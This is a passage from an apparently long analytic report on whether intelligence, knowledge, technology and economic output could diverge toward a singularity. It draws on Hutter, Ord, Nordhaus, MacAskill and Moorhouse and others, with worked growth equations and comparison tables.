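In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter asks whether intelligence has an upper limit of its own. He uses his and Shane Legg's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score is its average expected performance across all the environments it might face, weighted toward simpler ones. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and a theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but programs can come closer and closer to it. *From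 AGI to ASI* (2026) calls AIXI the strongest known theoretical upper bound on machine intelligence.

A maximum score seems to make infinite intelligence impossible. Hutter is more cautious, because in a society of agents all close to AIXI, a tiny advantage might decide which survive or gain power. He also doubts that people are already close to the best possible at achieving their goals, but says he cannot rule it out.

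The bound applies to how well an agent uses information, not to how much it has. Ord notes that even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world. It could keep adding to its knowledge after its reasoning had stopped improving.

Hutter also separates intelligence from speed. If an agent thinks faster while its environment stays the same, it can consider each observation for longer, but what it can conclude from the same information is probably limited. If the environment speeds up instead, the agent gets more information for each decision and has less time to think about it. In noughts and crosses, where perfect play is easy, a program that runs a million times faster plays no better. If extra computing power is used to run more agents rather than faster ones, each agent remains as limited as before, and Hutter thinks it unclear whether a larger society would be more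 intelligent as a whole. So intelligence might remain finite even if computing power diverged, as in Solomonoff's model.

Ord expects that an intelligence explosion could end far below the theoretical maximum. The best possible silicon chip may be much worse than the best possible computer, and the best neural network much worse than the best algorithm. AI systems may also lack training data for some skills, particularly skills people find hard to put into words. Explosions that start from different systems could therefore end at different levels.

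### Infinite computation in general relativity

Hutter mentions that some physical theories, taken in isolation, allow infinitely many calculations in a finite time. The simplest hypothetical example is a Zeno machine, which completes each step in half the time of the previous one. Hutter thinks the laws of physics as a whole probably forbid such computation, but two proposals based on general relativity deserve a closer look.

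Tipler's Omega Point theory relies on the collapse of the universe. If the universe collapsed faster in some directions than in others, it would develop temperature differences, which intelligent beings could use as a source of energy. This energy would grow without limit as the universe shrank, so computers could keep getting faster and complete infinitely many calculations before the end. The Bekenstein bound would allow unlimited information if the energy grew by a larger factor than the radius shrank. The beings would also have to spread through the whole universe and steer its collapse.

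Cosmology has since made the theory much less likely. In 1998, two teams of astronomers studying distant supernovae found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If the dark energy that causes this keeps a constant density, the universe will expand forever rather than collapse. In 2024 and 2025, a large galaxy survey called DESI found hints that dark energy may be weakening. This would make the distant future less certain, but weaker dark energy does not by itself imply a collapse.

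The other proposal uses a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, in which one observer can receive signals from the whole of another's infinite future within a finite time. The inside of an idealised rotating black hole has this property. Goldbach's conjecture claims that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a computer outside the hole tests each of these numbers and sends a signal if it finds one that is not. An observer who falls into the hole would receive any such signal before reaching a boundary called the inner horizon. If the observer reached the boundary without a signal, the conjecture would be true, although no ordinary computer can establish this by checking cases.

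This setup faces serious physical objections. Near the inner horizon, the signals and all other incoming radiation would arrive faster and faster, and their energy would rise without limit. This would probably kill the observer and destroy the horizon. Real black holes are also thought to evaporate eventually, and the computer would need endless energy and memory. Even if the setup worked, the observer would learn only the answer to one yes-or-no question. An infinite computation can therefore produce a finite amount of knowledge, and an observer with finite memory could store only a finite amount.

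### Does the divergence date mark a change of regime?

Johansen and Sornette interpret a divergence as a sign of a coming change of regime and compare it to a critical point in physics, where a material changes from one phase to another. Sandberg also defends divergent models that fail before t*, and Ord adds that a hyperbola might fit for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of capability. Similarly, exponential growth is a good model of bacteria in a dish until they run out of food.

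It is possible to check how well t* predicts a change of regime if the cause is a fixed ceiling. Take the power law with initial growth of 2% a year, and add a factor that shrinks to zero as x approaches 1,000:

dx/dt = 0.02·x^φ·(1 − x/1000)

With φ = 2, the original equation diverges at year 50, and x grows fastest about four months later. Even if the ceiling is only 10, growth peaks in year 57, so the divergence date t* is a good guide to the peak when φ = 2. It is a poor guide with φ = 1.1 and a ceiling of 1,000, because x then grows fastest in year 254, about 250 years before the original equation diverges in year 500.

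Growth may also end for reasons other than a physical limit. Population stopped following von Foerster's curve half a century before the predicted date because people began to have fewer children, which his equation could not predict because it did not include family size.

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* makes a similar criticism of divergent models in general, and adds that their singularity dates move as new data arrive. Population data up to the year 800 would have led to a predicted singularity about 300 years ahead, and data up to 1800 to one about 30 years ahead. Both dates passed without a divergence. People who look for a change of regime near a predicted date can usually find one afterwards. A model of economic output put the singularity in 2005, close to the financial crisis of 2008, but the paper considers this a coincidence.

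More data might not make the date of the divergence much clearer. In the random model of *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, the uncertainty about the remaining time stays the same fraction of that time until the divergence, even for someone who knows the equation exactly. The standard deviation is 58% of the expected wait if each improvement doubles the rate at which further improvements arrive, and 7% if each improvement raises that rate by only 1%.

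These are strong objections to treating t* as the date of a particular event, but weaker objections to using a divergent model for the period before t*, where it can make definite predictions. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates of r, the ratio λ/β, that range from 1.2 to 1.9. It calculates that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI did all the research, r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared. In this forecast, the acceleration lasts only as long as r is above 1. Researchers could find the forecast wrong without waiting for a divergence, but only if they also measured r and the possible bottlenecks. Otherwise, a slower rise in the pace of progress could mean either that the model was wrong or that one of its conditions no longer held.

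## Would a knowledge singularity bring a technological or civilisational one?

Even if knowledge follows a divergent curve for as long as physics allows, technology, the economy and people's understanding need not follow it, because each link in the chain depends on a separate assumption. Writers on the singularity seldom state these assumptions. The calculations below for slow adoption and for an economy with two inputs are original to this report.

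### When technology lags behind knowledge

Let K be knowledge and T the technology in use. If T rises without bound as K rises, and does so without delay, then both become infinite on the same date. This is true even if T grows only as log K. But if there is a ceiling on what knowledge can achieve, T stays finite. For example, engineers with unlimited knowledge still could not build a bridge stronger than the best possible material allows.

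New knowledge also takes time to come into use. A simple equation for this is

dT/dt = (K − T)/τ

where τ is the adoption lag. If knowledge stopped growing, people would close about 63% of the gap between K and T in τ years. Multiplying both sides by e^(t/τ) and integrating from the start gives

T(t) = e^(−t/τ)·[T0 + (1/τ)·∫ K(s)·e^(s/τ) ds]

The exponential factors stay bounded up to a finite t*, so T becomes infinite only if the area under the curve of K up to t* is infinite. That area is infinite for K = 1/(t* − t), but for K = 1/√(t* − t) it is 2√t*, so T is still finite when K diverges.

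The table gives an example of each case with a lag of ten years. K and T start at 1, and K diverges in year 50.

| Time | K = 50/(50 − t) | T | K = √(50/(50 − t)) | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 25 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Year 40 | 5 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Year 49 | 50 | 10 | 7.1 | 2.9 |
| One second before year 50 | 1.6 billion | 95 | 40,000 | 4.0 |
| Year 50 | infinite | infinite | infinite | 4.0 |

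The first curve has a returns exponent of 2 and the second has one of 3. In general, with a constant lag, technology diverges along with knowledge if φ is above 1 but no more than 2, and stays finite if φ is above 2. Stronger feedback therefore makes infinite technology less likely, because more of the growth in knowledge comes too late for anyone to use. Even in the first case, technology's divergence is almost entirely formal, since T is only 95 one second before it becomes infinite.

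AI systems might also help people adopt new technology faster, so τ could shrink. If τ always equalled the time left until t*, the ratio of technology to knowledge on the second curve would approach two thirds, so technology would also become infinite at t*.

The equation assumes that people adopt a little of each discovery immediately. If every discovery takes ten years to come into use, perhaps because someone has to build a factory, technology in year 50 reflects the knowledge of year 40, which is only 5 on the first curve. Mathematically, technology still diverges ten years after knowledge does, but only if researchers can do without the new technology. If they need it for their work, the delay becomes part of the feedback loop, and neither knowledge nor technology diverges.

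### From technology to the whole economy

Now suppose that an economy has two equally important inputs, information technology (A) and everything else (B), and that its output is

1/(0.5/A + 0.5/B)

This is the constant-elasticity function from the discussion of AI research, with σ = 1/2. When A and B are both 1, output is 1, and making A infinite raises output only to 2. From then on, output grows as fast as B. If σ is 1 or more, infinite A makes output infinite too. The outcome therefore depends on how easily information can replace labour, energy and materials.

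In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2017) studies this question empirically. He describes an economic singularity as a boundary beyond which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth rise rapidly. For his calculations, he sets the threshold at growth of 20% a year, which would double output in less than four years.

In his model, people produce output with labour and information capital, and information capital improves at a constant rate, h. If σ is below 1, information capital earns a shrinking share of income, and growth falls towards the growth rate of labour. If σ is above 1, information capital eventually accounts for nearly all production, and the growth rate of output approaches

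h + s·c·e^(h·t)

where s is the share of output that people invest and c is a constant. Nordhaus calls this growth unbounded. But a growth rate that rises exponentially produces a double exponential, as in Kurzweil's equation, so output is finite at every date.

His simulation sets h at 10% a year and σ at 1.25, with a constant labour force. Growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* points out that this happens "even though the rate of innovation never changes". An economic singularity in Nordhaus's sense therefore doesn't require knowledge to diverge, or even to accelerate.

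Labour productivity can become infinite without much effect. Nordhaus observes that each pilot's productivity doubles when an airline cuts the crew from two pilots to one. It becomes infinite when a drone replaces the last pilot, even if the number of flights stays the same.

### Nordhaus's tests

Consumers could also shift their spending towards the goods that improve fastest. Nordhaus finds no sign of this in 89 categories of US consumption since 1929. The categories whose prices fell most tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed total growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even a strong shift towards these categories could not produce a singularity in his model, because consumption would grow only as fast as the fastest sector.

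His six main tests therefore concern production. If an economic singularity were approaching, σ should be above 1, and both productivity growth and capital's share of income should be rising. The stock of capital should also be rising faster and faster relative to output, and information capital should be a growing part of it. The sixth test is for productivity growth missing from official statistics. Any improvement in computers that is left out of the statistics should appear as faster productivity growth in the industries that use them.

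Nordhaus concluded from US data up to about 2015 that "the Singularity is not near", and he kept that conclusion when the study appeared in a journal in 2021. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a web page launched in June 2026, covers three of his indicators and several others. The table compares his results with the page's 1 July 2026 update.

| Test | Nordhaus's result | Stanford, July 2026 |
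|---|---|---|
| Is σ for labour and capital above 1? | Ambiguous, about 1 | Left out, hard to estimate |
| Is productivity growth rising? | No, it peaked in the 1950s | Neutral |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes, but it reaches 80% only around 2100 | Strong evidence |
| Is the ratio of capital to output accelerating? | No, it has fallen slowly | Left out, could move either way |
| Is information capital a growing share of all capital? | Yes, but it is over a century from 80% | One strong and two mild signs |
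| Do statistics miss rapid productivity growth? | No sign of it outside computing | Left out, no regular data |

The 80% figure comes from Nordhaus's simulation, where growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. He got the date by extending the recent trend in a straight line, which is a weak test of a theory in which slow trends eventually speed up. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* also objects that Nordhaus used a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions. Another participant accepts the results as evidence against an early singularity but still gives one a meaningful probability.

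The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rates two of its twelve indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral, and sees "no decisive evidence" overall. Output, productivity and total energy use are growing at about their usual rates. Real interest rates should rise if people expect to be much richer. The Lab rated them as neutral in an earlier version of its page and as mild evidence in July.

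An indicator counts as strong evidence if it exceeds 95% of the values expected had it stayed near its 2010 level. Capital's share of income passes this test because it has continued an upward trend that began before today's AI. Even if nothing had changed since 2010, two or three of the twelve indicators would be expected to reach at least a mild rating by chance. Six did, but several of them measure overlapping kinds of capital, so they are not six independent signs.

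The link from knowledge to output may be weaker than the link from machines to output. Trammell and Korinek (2023) argue in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it alone. If they are right, a laboratory could have a software explosion while the rest of the economy grew at its usual pace, at least until robots automated production.

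### More knowledge and less foresight

The knowledge in a growth model is the whole world's, and one person can learn only so much of it, so people would not understand everything even if knowledge became infinite. Suppose someone knows everything in year 0, when K is 1, and learns another 0.02 a year. By year 49 she knows almost twice as much as before, but only 4% of the total, which has risen to 50. If the other 96% includes what will decide her job or her health, she can predict less of her own future than she could in year 0, when she knew half as much.

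Foresight can also shrink because the same amount of change takes less time. If people can work out the consequences of one doubling of technology, and the level of technology in year t is 50/(50 − t), they can see 25 years ahead in year 0 but only one year ahead in year 48.

Competition can also make prediction harder. Sandberg describes a model by Hamacher, who thought Moravec's and Kurzweil's equations left out competition and coordination problems. In the model, producers decide how much to make based on the last price, and the amount they supply determines the next price. Depending on how strongly buyers and producers respond, prices may settle, cycle or become chaotic. When Hamacher changed the settings to imitate one technology replacing another, markets became more likely to have a prediction horizon, so prices become harder to forecast even as new technologies add to what people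 know how to make.

A knowledge singularity could occur with or without an epistemic singularity, depending on whether the means of understanding keep pace with change. Specialists already spare other people from having to learn most things, and AI systems might explain new discoveries or forecast their effects.

### A century of progress in a decade

A society can lose its ability to keep up long before anything becomes infinite. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They reason that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that done by people, so total research effort will grow much faster once the two are comparable.

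"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates this by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into one decade. People land on the Moon less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within a day, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

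The danger comes from uneven acceleration. If people, parliaments and courts all sped up tenfold along with technology, history would take the same course in less time. But people cannot think ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

One measure of the strain is the amount of change during a single decision. Suppose technology normally improves by 2% a year, compounded continuously, and a new law takes five years to pass. Technology is then about a tenth better when the law comes into force than when it was proposed. At ten times the pace, it is 2.7 times as good, and the law may well address a problem that no longer exists. The amount of change depends only on the growth rate multiplied by the time a decision takes. Constant growth of 20% a year is an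 ordinary exponential, but it strains institutions just as much as a hyperbola does when its growth rate passes 20%.

Some of the delays are matters of choice. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that US regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law requires at least 15 days' notice. A legislature could shorten that period. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers could also help people decide faster, but they expect human thinking and institutional schedules to remain bottlenecks. Progress would also be uneven, because mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while drug development would still have to wait for slow experiments. The thought experiment therefore makes severe strain plausible, but it can't show whether institutions would fail or adapt.

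### Breaks without divergence

A civilisational break may not require any acceleration. In the linear takeover described earlier, machine ability starts at 10 and gains 2 points a year. If human ability ranges from 90 to 110, machines remain below everyone for 40 years and then pass the entire human range in ten. Sandberg adds that people notice differences in ability much less when the abilities are far below the human level, so steady progress may look like a sudden jump. Suppose the impression a machine makes starts at 1 and doubles with every 10 points of ability. It rises to 16 in the first 20 years, but from 256 to 1,024 in the ten years when machines pass people.

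The shape of this curve depends on the scale, but machines overtake people in the same year on any scale that ranks them in the same order.

Robin Hanson's economic version uses price instead of ability. Suppose a machine that can do a worker's job costs 32 times the worker's wage, and its price halves every two years. For ten years no employer has a reason to buy one. Two years later it costs half as much as the worker. Hanson found that an economy could switch this way from human to machine labour within a few years, and that output would then double in months. One reason is that factories can make more machines on demand, while people take years to grow up. His model doesn't assume that faster economic growth speeds up technological progress.

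Others expect the break to come from a new form of organisation. The systems theorist Valentin Turchin used the term "metasystem transition" for the emergence of a new level of control over previously separate systems. For example, single cells joined to form animals, and animals formed societies. At first the new level mostly coordinates its parts, but later the parts specialise and come to depend on the whole. Sandberg points out that the idea is mostly qualitative, since nobody can predict when a transition will happen without a detailed model of the parts. It is also unclear whether similar circumstances would lead to similar forms of organisation.

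In a random network, gradual growth can produce an abrupt change of this kind. If a million people form links at random and average half a link each, the largest connected group contains only a few dozen people. At an average of one and a half links, 58% of them belong to a single group. This large group starts to form when the average passes one, even if links are added at a constant rate. The change resembles a phase transition in physics, such as the sudden freezing of water that has been cooling steadily.

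Francis Heylighen, who also writes about the evolution of complex systems, combines the two ideas. In Sandberg's summary, he argues that competition for resources leads people to do more with less, and that solutions spread because people leave them where others can find and improve them. He expects this to join humanity into a global "superorganism" fairly soon. He compares the process to a model by Korotayev in which population is N, technology is T, and

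dN/dt = a·(b·T − N)·N

dT/dt = c·N·T

Both quantities become infinite at the same time. The first equation resembles the one for adoption, with population following technology, but the lag, 1/(a·N), shrinks as population grows. Heylighen's forecast does not depend on either quantity becoming infinite. He accepts that population stopped following the hyperbola in the 1970s and suggests that parents began to invest more in fewer children, who then contribute more to technology.

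In *The singularity as a phase transition* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales agree with Johansen and Sornette that a divergent curve signals a coming change of regime. Nagy and colleagues examined six long records of progress in storing, transmitting and processing information. Growth was faster than exponential in all six, and a hyperbola usually fitted better than Kurzweil's double exponential.

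Such a trend must end before the divergence date, but we can't infer from this how large the change will be. World population, one of their examples, departed from its hyperbolic trend over several decades without a general collapse or a new kind of society. A divergent trend in knowledge could end the same way.

### Which singularity implies which

In the table, a civilisational break means a lasting change in how societies work, and φ is the returns exponent for knowledge.

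| If this happens | Does this follow? | Under what assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge becomes infinite | Technology becomes infinite | Yes, if technology has no ceiling and people adopt it at once, or with a constant lag if φ is at most 2 |
| Information technology becomes infinite | Output becomes infinite | Yes, if σ is 1 or more, or if every other essential input becomes infinite too |
| Knowledge becomes infinite | People lose their foresight | Only if change outpaces their means of understanding it |
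| Knowledge becomes infinite | Civilisation breaks with its past | Only if the growth transforms technology or institutions before it leaves the curve |
| The economy grows by more than 20% a year | Knowledge becomes infinite | No, steady progress is enough if σ is above 1 |
| Civilisation breaks with its past | Something becomes infinite | No, a threshold or a new form of organisation is enough |
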